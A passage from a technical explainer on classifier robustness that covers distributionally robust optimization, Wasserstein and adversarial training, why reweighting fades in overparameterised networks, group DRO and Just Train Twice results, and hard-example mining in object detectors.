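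The Pearson ball shifts weight more gradually. *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2018) gives a formula in which each weight is 1 plus √δ times the number of standard deviations by which the example's loss exceeds the mean, provided that no weight is negative. The standard deviation of the losses is 0.76. With δ = 0.5, each hard example gets a weight of 2.41 and each easy one 0.65, and the weighted loss is 1.02. At δ = 4 the weights are 5 and 0, the same as for CVaR.

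With the KL divergence, the weights are proportional to exp(Lᵢ/γ). A smaller δ means a larger γ and more even weights. AdaBoost's weights have the same form, with −y·F(x) in place of the loss and γ = 1.

None of these opponents can use an input that is missing from the training set. Kuhn and colleagues trace this to how fast f grows. If f grows faster than linearly, as it does for the Pearson and KL divergences, putting any probability on a new input makes the divergence infinite. The total variation distance, with f(r) = |r − 1|/2, grows only linearly, so a total variation ball of radius 0.1 lets the opponent put a tenth of the probability on any input. Most work on DRO rules this out by explicitly restricting the ball to the training points.

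Now suppose that further training gets all ten examples right. Their surrogate losses are still positive, so reweighting can still influence training. But each example has a 0-1 loss of zero, so the weighted 0-1 loss is zero for any choice of weights, even if one of the inputs lies very close to the decision boundary.

### Moving probability to new inputs

The Wasserstein distance between two distributions measures how much work it takes to turn one into the other, as if they were piles of sand. The work for each grain depends on how far it moves, and the distance is based on the least total work needed to move all the grains. A Wasserstein ball around the training distribution includes distributions on inputs that never occurred in the training data, as long as those inputs are close enough to ones that did.

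The 1-Wasserstein distance is the average distance that probability mass moves. The ∞-Wasserstein distance is the largest distance that any of the mass moves, however little of it goes that far. The ∞ refers to how the moves of different examples are combined, so the length of each move can be measured in any norm, including l2 and l-infinity.

Suppose the ten correctly classified inputs are numbers, the decision boundary is a single point, and an input that lands on the boundary counts as an error. One input is 0.02 from the boundary, two are 0.14 from it and the other seven are 0.5 from it. An opponent with an ∞-Wasserstein limit of 0.03 can move each input by at most 0.03, so it can cause only one error. An opponent with a 1-Wasserstein limit of 0.03 can move the inputs by at most 0.03 on average, which is a total of 10 × 0.03 = 0.3 divided among them in any way. It can cause three errors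 by moving the closest input by 0.02 and the next two by 0.14 each. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) describes the 1-Wasserstein case as the geometry of an average budget and the ∞-Wasserstein case as the geometry of a worst displacement.

The ∞-Wasserstein ball leads directly to adversarial training. It limits how far each example can move, so the adversary does best by finding the worst permitted change to each one. If labels stay fixed, the maximum average loss over distributions in the ball therefore equals the average of each example's maximum loss, which is the objective of Mądry and colleagues. *Adversarial flows* (2024) proves this equivalence for a distance that measures the largest move of any input and is infinite if a label changes. *Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks* (2025) credits Staib and Jegelka with observing in 2017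 that adversarial training is a special case of Wasserstein DRO.

Under an average budget, the worst-case loss is at most the ordinary loss plus the budget times the loss's Lipschitz constant, which is the fastest rate at which the loss can change with the input. Kuhn and colleagues report that this bound is exact for logistic regression. The two linear classifiers from the first section, with weights (3, −1) and (1, 1), both have a logistic loss of 0.13 on each of the two training points, so their losses stay equal under any reweighting. If moves are measured in the l-infinity norm, the Lipschitz constants are the l1 norms of the weights, 4 and 2. With a budget of 0.03, the worst-case losses are about 0.25 and 0.19, so Wasserstein DRO selects (1, 1), the classifier with the larger input margin.

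For neural networks the average-budget problem is intractable in general. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, replace the fixed budget with a price on movement. Each training input x contributes the loss

max over x′ of [ L(θ, x′, y) − γ·c(x′, x) ],

where c is the cost of moving x to x′, typically a squared distance, and γ is the price. By duality, the worst-case loss over a Wasserstein ball of radius ρ equals the smallest value, over all γ ≥ 0, of γρ plus the average of this penalised loss.

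When the penalty is γ times the squared distance moved, the adversary moves inputs further where the loss rises faster. If the loss rises linearly with slope g, the best move has length g/(2γ). At γ = 10, an input where the slope is 2 moves by 0.1 and one where the slope is 0.2 moves by 0.01. Under a perturbation set that allows changes of up to 0.05, both would move by 0.05.

A large enough penalty γ also makes the worst perturbation easy to compute. If the slope of the loss changes gradually with the input, the expression in brackets becomes concave, and gradient ascent is certain to find its single peak. Training then converges at the usual rate for non-convex problems, and Sinha and colleagues can compute an upper bound on the worst-case loss that stronger attacks cannot invalidate. Their method takes 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, much like other forms of adversarial training.

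The guarantee covers only small to moderate robustness, because a larger ball lowers the penalty for perturbing inputs, and the search for the worst perturbation is then no longer a concave problem. It also excludes networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), the most common building block, because their slope jumps where two linear pieces meet. Sinha and colleagues prove that finding the worst perturbation for these networks is NP-hard, so an efficient method is unlikely to exist. They recommend smooth units instead.

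An opponent can also reweight the data and perturb the inputs at the same time. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines Wasserstein moves, which represent the attack, with a KL term, which represents the error from a finite sample. Wasserstein DRO alone suffers from robust overfitting, meaning that robust accuracy falls on test data while it still rises on training data. In the paper's experiments, the combination significantly reduced this overfitting.

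### When adversarial reweighting returns the ordinary classifier

Hu and colleagues proved that training a classifier against the worst weights in an f-divergence ball largely does not make it robust to changes in the data. They call the worst-case weighted loss the adversarial risk, although the inputs stay the same.

Their first theorem concerns the 0-1 loss, which counts every mistake as 1. The opponent therefore gains nothing by weighting one mistake more than another, and the adversarial risk depends only on the error rate R. For the Pearson divergence, it is R + √(δR(1 − R)) until it reaches 1. With δ = 0.5, an error rate of 10% becomes 31% and an error rate of 20% becomes 48%. Once R reaches two thirds, the opponent can put all the weight on mistakes, so the adversarial risk stays at 1. Below that point, a lower error rate always means a lower adversarial risk, so tuning a classifier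 by its adversarial 0-1 risk selects the one with the lowest ordinary error.

Actual training uses a surrogate loss, where the size of a mistake matters. The second theorem covers an idealised case in which the true distribution is known, the classifier can be any measurable function and f is differentiable. Minimising the surrogate in the ordinary way must give the best possible classifier, and the surrogate must depend only on y·f(x) or, with several classes, treat all classes alike. The logistic and exponential losses meet these conditions. Under these assumptions, adversarial reweighting also gives inputs their most probable label under the training distribution, at least where the worst-case weights are positive.

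The third theorem drops the ideal assumptions and applies to finite data and any model with a single real-valued output, including deep networks, as long as the loss is differentiable. Every stationary point of adversarial reweighting, where the gradient of the objective is zero, is also a stationary point of ERM with a steeper loss, whose slope is the original slope multiplied by a function that never falls as the original loss rises. The opponent's weights have the same effect because they multiply each example's gradient by a number that grows with its loss.

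For the KL divergence and the logistic loss, we can work out the steeper loss by hand. If γ = 1, each weight is proportional to exp(log(1 + exp(−y·f(x)))), which is 1 + exp(−y·f(x)). Multiplying the slope of the logistic loss by this factor gives the slope of the exponential loss. Logistic regression with worst-case reweighting therefore has the same stationary points as AdaBoost's exponential loss without reweighting.

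Hu and colleagues conclude that the reweighting does more harm than good in classification, because a steeper loss makes the classifier sensitive to outliers without making it robust in terms of 0-1 errors. They accept that it may bring real robustness in regression, where training and testing can use the same loss. The third theorem doesn't mean that reweighting leaves a model unchanged when the model is too simple to fit the data, because such a model can end up with quite different boundaries under two surrogate losses. *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2020) states that Wasserstein sets have close links to adversarial training, whereas f-divergence sets seem to have no strong theoretical connection with it.

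### Weights for groups instead of single examples

The proofs rely on the opponent's freedom to weight each example separately, so Hu and colleagues restrict that freedom. The user divides the data into groups, for example by class or by where they were collected, and the opponent may change only the share of each group, so all examples in a group have the same weight.

A classifier with lower ordinary error can therefore have higher error once the opponent reweights the data. Suppose a small group makes up 10% of the data. Classifier A is wrong on 10% of each group, while classifier B is perfect on the large group and wrong on 90% of the small one. B has the lower overall error, at 9% compared with A's 10%. If the opponent can triple the share of the small group, B's error rises to 27% and A's stays at 10%.

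Hu and colleagues compared the methods using linear models and the KL divergence with δ = 0.5. The table gives percentage error rates, first on ordinary test data and then under the worst permitted change in class proportions.

| Data set | ERM, ordinary | Free weights, ordinary | Group weights, ordinary | ERM, shifted | Free weights, shifted | Group weights, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
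| Adult (census records) | 15.3 | 15.4 | 18.7 | 30.4 | 30.4 | 19.1 |
| Letter (letter shapes) | 14.3 | 15.2 | 19.3 | 36.6 | 34.7 | 22.5 |
| MNIST (digits) | 10.0 | 11.5 | 12.7 | 14.4 | 15.9 | 13.8 |
| Satimage (satellite data) | 25.2 | 30.8 | 32.2 | 39.5 | 47.9 | 39.6 |

Free weights gave little or no protection and sometimes made both error rates worse. Group weights helped a great deal on Adult and Letter, though they raised ordinary error there by three to five points, and they did not help on Satimage. The benefit also depends on the user guessing in advance which groups will matter. Group DRO applies the same idea to neural networks, where it has a different problem. Changing each group's share still adds no new inputs.

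### Errors too rare to sample

CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, has 50,000 training images. Suppose a classifier fails on a region of inputs that has a probability of one in a million. The chance that at least one of 50,000 independent draws falls in that region is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^50,000, or about 5%. About 19 out of 20 training sets of that size would therefore contain no example from the region to reweight. It takes about three million draws to have a 95% chance of getting at least one.

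Statisticians estimate such rare probabilities by importance sampling. They draw inputs from a distribution q that produces inputs in the suspected region more often than the natural distribution p does, and they multiply each result by p/q to correct for the oversampling. Suppose the error region has a probability of one in a million under p, and q puts half its probability there, spread in proportion to p. Each hit then counts as two millionths. About 50 out of 100 draws will be hits, which gives an estimate of one in a million with a typical error of 10%. Ordinary sampling needs about 100 million draws to be as precise.

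The weights in an f-divergence ball are also importance weights, since they turn an average over data from P into an estimate of the average under Q. But the data came from P before anyone chose Q. In the CVaR example, the estimate depends on only two of the ten examples, and it would be no better if Q favoured a region containing none of the ten.

An adversary that perturbs inputs in effect chooses q after seeing the classifier. It doesn't have to wait for a rare input, because it can use the gradient of the loss to search for one. It needs only a single failure, so it can also skip the correction by p/q. Without that correction, the number of adversarial examples an attack finds is not an estimate of how often the classifier will fail in ordinary use. The search also stays within the perturbation set around its starting inputs, so it misses any error region that is far from all of them.

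### Hard images that nobody altered

Searching a much larger pool of natural data can also reveal rare failures. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) introduced ImageNet-A, a test set of unaltered photographs that image classifiers get wrong. Its creators downloaded many pictures from iNaturalist, Flickr and DuckDuckGo and ran them through ResNet-50, a widely used network trained on ImageNet. They removed the images it classified correctly and those where it gave the correct class a confidence above 15%. This left 7,500 images in 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, according to *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021).

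This filtering is the most extreme form of reweighting, since it gives zero weight to every image that is easy for the network. It worked only because the pool was so large. Filtering ImageNet's own test set this way would have left some classes with no images after the first round.

*Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) reports that networks not used to filter the ImageNet-A images also misclassify them, so the images' difficulty is not specific to one network. In the same tests, adversarial training lowered accuracy on ImageNet-A, while some other methods raised it by a few per cent. These results date from 2021 and earlier, so they are weak evidence of how today's models would score. They are evidence, though, that training on constructed hard examples does not automatically prepare a classifier for natural ones.

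### From random noise to the nearest error

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue that the errors one can sample and the errors one has to search for are often parts of the same region. They add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of an image and measure the share μ of noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong. For a linear classifier, only the part of the noise that points straight at the decision boundary matters. That part is a single Gaussian variable with standard deviation σ, whatever the number of pixels. The l2 distance d from the clean image to the boundary must therefore satisfy

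d = −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the distance to the nearest error is 0.23. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so the noise typically has a length of 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.5. The nearest error is therefore more than 20 times closer to the image than the noisy samples are. Even an error rate of one in a million implies an error at a distance of 0.48. Sampling can show that an error region exists, but the samples land far from the region's closest point to the image, which is the point an attack finds.

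Neural networks are not linear, so Ford and colleagues tested whether the formula holds for them. For each test image, they found the noise level that gave a 1% error rate and compared it with the distance to the nearest error that PGD could find. Most CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images were close to the linear prediction. With noise of σ = 0.08, the model classified 0.1% of the noisy copies of one ImageNet image as "miniature poodle". The formula predicts such an error at a distance of 0.246, and the attack found one at 0.189. But an attack allowed to target any wrong class found an error at 0.024, so errors under noise can show that an error is nearby without showing how close the nearest one is.

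Ford and colleagues also use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality to show that, for any classifier, linear or not, the median distance from a noisy copy to its nearest error is at most −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ), where μ is the error rate in noise. To push that median to 0.5 with σ = 0.1, a classifier must have an error rate in noise below about three in ten million. However, the theorem bounds distances from the noisy copies, so it doesn't prove that there is an error near the clean image. The only evidence for that is that experiments agree with the linear formula.

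Training experiments are partly consistent with a connection between robustness to noise and robustness to attacks. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 let a network withstand more noise, and training on noisy images moderately improved its resistance to attacks. Several published defences that later proved ineffective had also failed to improve accuracy on noisy images, so measuring that accuracy is an easy way to check new defences. But an adversarially trained MNIST network resisted small attacks without becoming more accurate on noisy images. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under the most severe loss of contrast was lower after adversarial training (55%) than after ordinary training (85%).

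A classifier's errors on ordinary test images seem to differ in kind from its adversarial errors. In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) studied a controlled visual task where they knew the correct decision boundary and could approximate training on unlimited data. The misclassified test images tended to lie close to the correct boundary and were hard for people too, while adversarial examples turned up almost everywhere and were often obvious mistakes. When they allowed only altered images that the task itself could have produced, 90% of the adversarial errors disappeared, and the rest resembled ordinary test errors. An attacker who can set pixel values directly can ignore that restriction.

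## Why reweighting often leaves a neural network unchanged

Reweighting matters most when a classifier cannot get every training example right. A straight line fitted to curved data has to be wrong somewhere, and the weights on the examples determine where. Large neural networks rarely face this trade-off because they are usually overparameterised, meaning they have enough parameters to fit every training example. Once a network fits them all, weighting some more heavily does little to improve the fit.

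### Weights that fade during training

Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested this on importance weighting, which multiplies each training example's loss by a fixed number, usually to make the training data resemble another population. They trained a network to tell cats from dogs on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images of each, using 17 weightings that ranged from 256:1 in favour of one class to 256:1 in favour of the other. For each weighting, they trained from nine random starting points for 1,000 epochs (passes through the data) and tracked the share of images the network labelled as dogs.

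Early in training, this share depended strongly on the weights, but the effect faded, and by the end most of the weightings gave the same results as unweighted training. When Byrd and Lipton took a majority vote over the nine runs for each weighting, 82% of the weightings agreed on the label of an average test image. Runs that differed only in their random starting point agreed 78% of the time. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because majority votes remove some of the randomness, but they suggest that the weights mattered little by then.

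The result also held for BERT, a language model that Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned to recognise whether two sentences have the same meaning. The most heavily weighted versions took more than 100 epochs to settle, but people usually stop after three or four, so the weights might well make a difference in ordinary use. Byrd and Lipton also mislabelled 5% of the cat and dog images in another test. The weights still had little effect, because the network could fit the wrong labels too.

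Three common additions to training had different effects:

- An L2 penalty, which adds a multiple of the squared length of the parameter vector to the loss, restored some of the weights' influence.
- Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not.
- Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, preserved some influence in a residual network even after 1,000 epochs. The influence disappeared when they removed it, and they could not fully explain why.

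Byrd and Lipton point out that when training relies on the L2 penalty, the effect of a 10:1 weighting depends on the strength of the penalty, which has no obvious connection with the reason for choosing 10:1.

Deleting part of one class from the training set made the network label more images as the other class, and weighting the loss to compensate did not restore the balance.

### Why the maximum-margin separator ignores the weights

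The experiments drew on a theorem about linear classifiers. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, studied a classifier with score w·x on separable data. The logistic loss is never exactly zero, so gradient descent can always lower it by making the parameters larger. They proved that after t steps

w(t) = ŵ·log t + ρ(t),

where ŵ is the shortest vector that gives y(w·x) ≥ 1 on every training example, and ρ(t) grows much more slowly than log t. The direction of w(t) therefore approaches that of ŵ, the maximum-margin separator. This is the boundary through the origin that lies as far as possible, in the l2 norm, from the nearest training example. The tendency of a training procedure to select one particular solution among many that fit the data is called its implicit bias.

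For a high score s = y(w·x), the logistic loss is almost exactly exp(−s), so an example with a score of 10 contributes about 150 times less to the gradient than one with a score of 5. If the parameters double, the scores become 20 and 10, and the ratio rises to about 22,000. As the parameters keep growing, eventually only the examples closest to the boundary affect its direction.

Multiplying an example's loss by v has the same effect as lowering its score by ln v, because v·exp(−s) = exp(−(s − ln v)). A weight of 256 is therefore equivalent to lowering the score by about 5.5, which becomes negligible as the scores grow without limit. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) gives a shorter argument, which is that a weight of 3 amounts to including an example three times, and extra copies of a point do not move the maximum-margin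 separator.

Suppose the input is a single number x and the score is wx + b. One example, at x = 1, has label +1 and weight 256, and another, at x = −1, has label −1 and weight 1. Under the exponential loss, the best b for any given w is ½ ln 256, or 2.77, so the boundary is at −2.77/w. That is −0.55 for w = 5, −0.28 for w = 10 and −0.06 for w = 50. The weight at first pushes the boundary away from the heavy example, but the boundary moves back towards the midpoint as w grows.

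This drift is extremely slow because the gradient shrinks in proportion to exp(−w). Reaching w = 50 takes about e⁴⁰ (2 × 10¹⁷) times as many steps as reaching w = 10. Stopping early or penalising large parameters keeps w finite and leaves the boundary off centre, which fits what Byrd and Lipton saw with the L2 penalty. Dropout, by contrast, does not penalise large parameters. The theorem describes a limit, so it doesn't explain why 1,000 epochs were enough for the weights to lose their effect in a deep network.

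Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved that on separable data, gradient descent on the weighted loss approaches the same separator whatever the weights, as long as each lies between 1/M and M for some fixed M. The weights only affect how quickly it gets there. The bound on the remaining distance is smallest when the weights are concentrated on the examples that determine the separator, so favouring examples near the boundary can speed up training. If the data are not separable, the weights permanently affect the part of the solution that depends on the inseparable examples.

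For a class of nonlinear networks, Xu and colleagues show that the example weights do not affect the limiting margin either, provided the penalty on the parameters shrinks to zero. The margin is the smallest value of y·f(x) on the training set after scaling the parameters to length 1. They also trained a second model alongside the classifier to set the weights. These weights were larger for examples with small margins at first and later converged to a constant.

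### Weights that change at every step

Hard-example methods keep changing the weights as the classifier improves. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) extends the analysis to these methods. Its term "generalised reweighting" covers any procedure that takes each gradient step on a weighted sum of the training losses, even if the weights depend on the current losses. ERM is the special case in which all weights are equal and fixed.

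The argument is simplest for the squared loss, ½(θ·x − y)², with a linear model θ. With step size η and weights qᵢ, one step changes the parameters by

−η · Σ qᵢ(θ·xᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ.

Each step is thus a combination of the training inputs, and the weights only change the coefficients. The parameters therefore always equal the starting point plus some combination of the training inputs. If the inputs are linearly independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others, exactly one such point fits every example. Any reweighting that drives the training loss to zero must end at that point, as ERM does from the same start.

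For instance, suppose the input (1, 0, 1) has target +1 and the input (0, 1, 1) has target −1. The parameters (1 − c, −1 − c, c) fit both examples for every value of c. Starting from zero, gradient descent can only reach vectors of the form a(1, 0, 1) + b(0, 1, 1), and the only one that fits both examples is (1, −1, 0), with a = 1 and b = −1. Giving the second example a hundred times the weight changes the path gradient descent takes, but it still converges to (1, −1, 0).

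Zhai and colleagues checked this with a linear model on six MNIST images, five zeros and a one. They compared ERM, importance weighting and group DRO, which repeatedly increases the weight of the group with the higher loss. Importance weighting gives the two digits equal total weight, so the image of the one counts five times as much as each zero. All three training losses fell to zero, and the three methods converged to the same parameter vector, with a length of about 0.63. With only six images and 784 parameters, the experiment illustrates the theorem but does not test realistic networks.

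The result also covers very wide neural networks trained with the squared loss. During training, the parameters of such a network barely move relative to its size, so a model that is linear in the parameters approximates it well. The argument about combinations of inputs then applies with each input replaced by the gradient of the network's output with respect to its parameters. Zhai and colleagues proved that the approximation holds throughout reweighted training. For any input of length at most 1, the difference between the final outputs under reweighting and ERM shrinks at least as fast as the width to the power −1/4. Making the network 10,000 times wider cuts this bound by a factor of ten.

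With the logistic loss, a linear model provably still approaches the maximum-margin separator if the example weights converge to positive values. This proof does not extend to wide networks trained without a penalty, because their parameters grow without limit and the linear approximation breaks down.

An L2 penalty keeps the parameters finite, but reweighting still has little effect if the penalty is weak. With the squared loss, if the penalised network still reaches a training loss below ε, its outputs differ from those of unpenalised ERM by at most a multiple of √ε in the limit of large width. In the MNIST experiment, the three methods still agreed with a penalty coefficient of 0.1. With a coefficient of 10, the training losses stayed above zero and the methods reached different solutions.

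The corresponding guarantee for the logistic loss is weaker. The penalised network is guaranteed to make the same decision as a maximum-margin separator only where the separator's margin exceeds a threshold proportional to 1/√(−log 2ε). Cutting ε from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁶ reduces this threshold by less than half.

### Where the theorems stop

These theorems assume a linear or very wide network and very long training. Most also require the example weights to stay away from zero, and the convergence guarantees require each weight to settle at a positive value. An example whose weight falls to zero can stop influencing training, much like the deleted images in Byrd and Lipton's experiment. CVaR DRO can violate the condition on weights because it trains only on the fraction of examples with the highest loss. The first squared-loss theorem still applies to CVaR DRO if the training loss on all the examples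 reaches zero.

These results don't cover AdaBoost, because it adds one weak classifier at a time instead of moving all the parameters along the gradient, and its example weights can cycle forever or shrink to zero for examples outside the cycle. It also has a different implicit bias. According to Soudry and colleagues, coordinate descent on the exponential loss with small enough steps converges to the largest margin relative to the l1 norm of the vote weights, whereas gradient descent does so relative to the l2 norm of the parameters.

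The weights also matter in AdaBoost because its weak classifiers can't fit the whole training set. If the weak learner were a network that fitted every example, its weighted error would be zero in the first round. Its vote weight would then be infinite, and there would be no mistakes to reweight.

### Networks that are not allowed to fit everything

Group DRO minimises the average loss of whichever group has the highest, using groups that the user defines in advance. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tested it on three data sets with a spurious correlation, a pattern that holds for most training examples but not all. In Waterbirds, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, which contains photographs of celebrities,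 the task is to recognise blond hair, and blond men are rare. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide how two sentences are related, and words such as "never" often accompany contradictions.

The method keeps a weight for each group and multiplies it by an exponential function of the group's loss, much as AdaBoost does with single examples. The table gives test accuracy, in percent, for the worst group.

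| Training | Data set | ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Waterbirds | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| Standard | CelebA | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| Standard | MultiNLI | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| Strong L2 penalty | Waterbirds | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| Strong L2 penalty | CelebA | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| Early stopping | CelebA | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| Early stopping | MultiNLI | 66.0 | 77.7 |

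With standard training, both methods fitted at least 99% of the training examples even in the worst group, so group DRO had almost nothing to improve. Sagawa and colleagues say it brought no improvement in this setting, although their figures show a 17-point gain on Waterbirds. The results on CelebA and MultiNLI match this explanation much better.

The strong penalties were 1,000 to 10,000 times the usual value and prevented the networks from fitting every training example. ERM then did poorly on the small groups, getting only 36% of the worst group right on the Waterbirds training set, while group DRO got 97.5% right. Regularisation made reweighting matter again and narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy. Neither regularisation nor group DRO was enough alone, and ERM with a strong penalty did worse than ordinary ERM.

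Fixed weights can work under these conditions too. After tuning the penalty and stopping time, Sagawa and colleagues reached 88.0% on Waterbirds by sampling all groups equally often, compared with 91.4% for group DRO and 63.7% for ERM. But on MultiNLI, equal sampling scored 64.8%, slightly below ERM.

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, avoid this by using a first network's mistakes instead. They train that network with ERM for a limited number of epochs and collect the training examples it gets wrong. They then train a second network on all the data, repeating each of those examples a chosen number of times. The first network's training has to stop early because the network might otherwise fit every example, leaving no mistakes to collect.

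The next table compares worst-group test accuracies in per cent. Liu and colleagues tuned every method for this measure. CivilComments is a dataset of online comments to be classified as toxic or not.

| Data set | ERM | CVaR DRO | Just Train Twice | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6 | 75.9 | 86.7 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 47.2 | 64.4 | 81.1 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 67.9 | 68.0 | 72.6 | 77.7 |
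| CivilComments | 57.4 | 60.5 | 69.3 | 69.9 |

On average, Just Train Twice closed 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ERM and group DRO. Waterbirds on land made up 1.2% of the Waterbirds training set but 19% of the misclassified examples that the method repeated. The choice of individual images within a group mattered little. When Liu and colleagues replaced each repeated image with a random one from the same group, worst-group accuracy fell only from 86.7% to 86%. The mistakes were useful mainly for identifying which groups needed more weight.

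Updating the list of mistakes during the second stage, as boosting would, made the results worse when done often. Worst-group accuracy was 77.1% with an update every 10 epochs and 88.6% with an update every 50. CVaR DRO reselects its hard examples at each step, and Liu and colleagues found that the worst group's share of them fluctuated widely.

Just Train Twice still needs group labels for a small validation set, which Liu and colleagues used to choose the stopping time, the penalty and the number of repeats. When they tuned for average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA, below the ERM figures in the table. This tuning tended to select weaker penalties and longer training, the conditions under which the theory predicts that weights stop mattering.

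Zhai and colleagues grant that early stopping helps on some easy tasks, but they cite two large comparisons on more realistic data where such methods did not significantly improve on ERM. The gain on CivilComments, a dataset from one of those comparisons, is an exception, but it is not strong evidence for searching out hard examples, because simply balancing the toxic and non-toxic comments worked about as well as group DRO there.

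### Changing the loss or the last layer

The weights lose their effect because the logistic loss falls exponentially at high scores. Wang and colleagues replace this tail with one that falls like 1/s^α, where s is the score and α is a positive constant. They proved that gradient descent on a linear model then approaches the direction that minimises

Σ vᵢ / (yᵢ θ·xᵢ)^α

among all θ of length 1 that classify every example correctly, where vᵢ is the weight of example i. The weights now appear in the limit itself.

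In the one-dimensional example, we can treat b as the parameter of a second input that always equals 1. With α = 1, the heavy example's score ends up about 6.3 times the light one's (the cube root of 256). The boundary converges to −0.73, whereas with the exponential loss it returns to zero.

Wang and colleagues also analysed a case with many more dimensions than examples, where one class has τ times as many training examples as the other but both are equally common in the test data. Under their assumptions, weighting the rare class by about τ³, instead of the usual importance weight of τ, makes the test error approach zero as the sample grows, while the maximum-margin separator has an error of at least 1/8. Because scores grow with the cube root of the weight, a weight of τ³ gives each rare example roughly τ times the score of a common one. In experiments with neural networks on CIFAR-10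 and CelebA, the new loss improved test accuracy by up to 9% over the usual loss with reweighting.

Logit adjustment changes the scores instead of the weights. In the exponential tail of the loss, adding a constant to a class's scores has the same effect as multiplying that class's loss by a constant, so the effect of the adjustment also fades unless training stops early or includes a penalty. Multiplying the scores by a different factor for each class changes the limit, but Wang and colleagues note that earlier work offers little guidance on choosing the factors.

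A third approach retrains only the last layer. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) proposes training a network with ERM, then refitting its last layer on a small set with equal numbers of examples from each group. The idea is that ERM already learns the relevant features, such as the shape of a bird, but gives too much weight to the background. Nguyen (2022), in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, trains the features on one part of the training data and the last layer on another, and reports results that compare well with those of group DRO and Just Train Twice.

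In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) found that on medical data, last-layer retraining can improve accuracy in the worst group but remains susceptible to spurious correlations. A simpler alternative is to balance the data itself. *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (2022) cites evidence that removing examples from large classes before ordinary training can also help the worst group. This fits Byrd and Lipton's finding that deleting examples had a lasting effect where weighting them did not.

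### A large margin in the wrong space

Among linear classifiers through the origin, the maximum-margin separator has the largest l2 input margin on its closest training example. Ordinary training therefore approaches the most robust boundary in this sense, with or without weights. The same boundary can be far from the most robust in another norm. Suppose an input has one coordinate of 1 and a hundred coordinates of 0.1, and its negation has the opposite label. The maximum-margin separator uses all the coordinates and has an l-infinity margin of 2/11, or about 0.18. A classifier that uses only the first coordinate has an l-infinity margin of 1.

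In a deep network, a large margin of the kind in the theorems does not even ensure a large l2 margin in input space. For wide networks, the theorems' margin is a distance in the space of gradients with respect to the parameters. A small change to an image can change its gradient greatly, just as a small change to an input can reverse many of AdaBoost's votes.

The wide-network theorem implies that reweighting preserves many adversarial examples, because the theorem covers altered inputs as well as natural ones. Suppose a network trained with ERM outputs 0.8 on an image and −0.6 on an adversarial copy. If reweighting changes its outputs by at most 0.1, the reweighted network outputs between −0.7 and −0.5 on the copy and makes the same mistake.

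Strong regularisation or a different loss can make a reweighted network differ from one trained with ERM, but the training set still contains no altered inputs. The worst-group accuracies of group DRO and Just Train Twice were also measured on unaltered test inputs, and Liu and colleagues treat resistance to adversarial examples as a separate kind of robustness. A network that recognises 87% of waterbirds on land could still misclassify nearly all of them after a change of 8/255 per pixel.

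## Hard-example mining and the problem of wrong labels

Group DRO and Just Train Twice use hard examples to help small groups. Engineers who build object detectors use them for a different reason. A detector must find every car, person or bottle in a photograph and draw a box around it. It does this by classifying thousands of regions of the image, nearly all of which show only background. Hard-example mining focuses on the regions with the highest loss, so that background such as sky and grass does not dominate training.

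### Mining within a training step

A detector that scans a whole image at every scale may have to classify 100,000 background regions for each object. Even if a first stage proposes likely regions, the ratio is still around 70 to 1. In the mid-1990s, Sung and Poggio trained a face detector on all their faces and a few random background patches, ran it on more images, added its false alarms to the training set and trained again. Neural networks learn in hundreds of thousands of small steps, and pausing to search for false alarms slows training too much.

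*Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining* (Shrivastava, Gupta and Girshick, 2016) moved the search for hard examples inside each training step. Each step uses two images with about 4,000 candidate regions in total. The network computes the loss on every region and discards any that largely overlap one with a higher loss, because keeping both would count the same mistake twice. It then updates its parameters using only the 64 remaining regions with the highest loss in each image.

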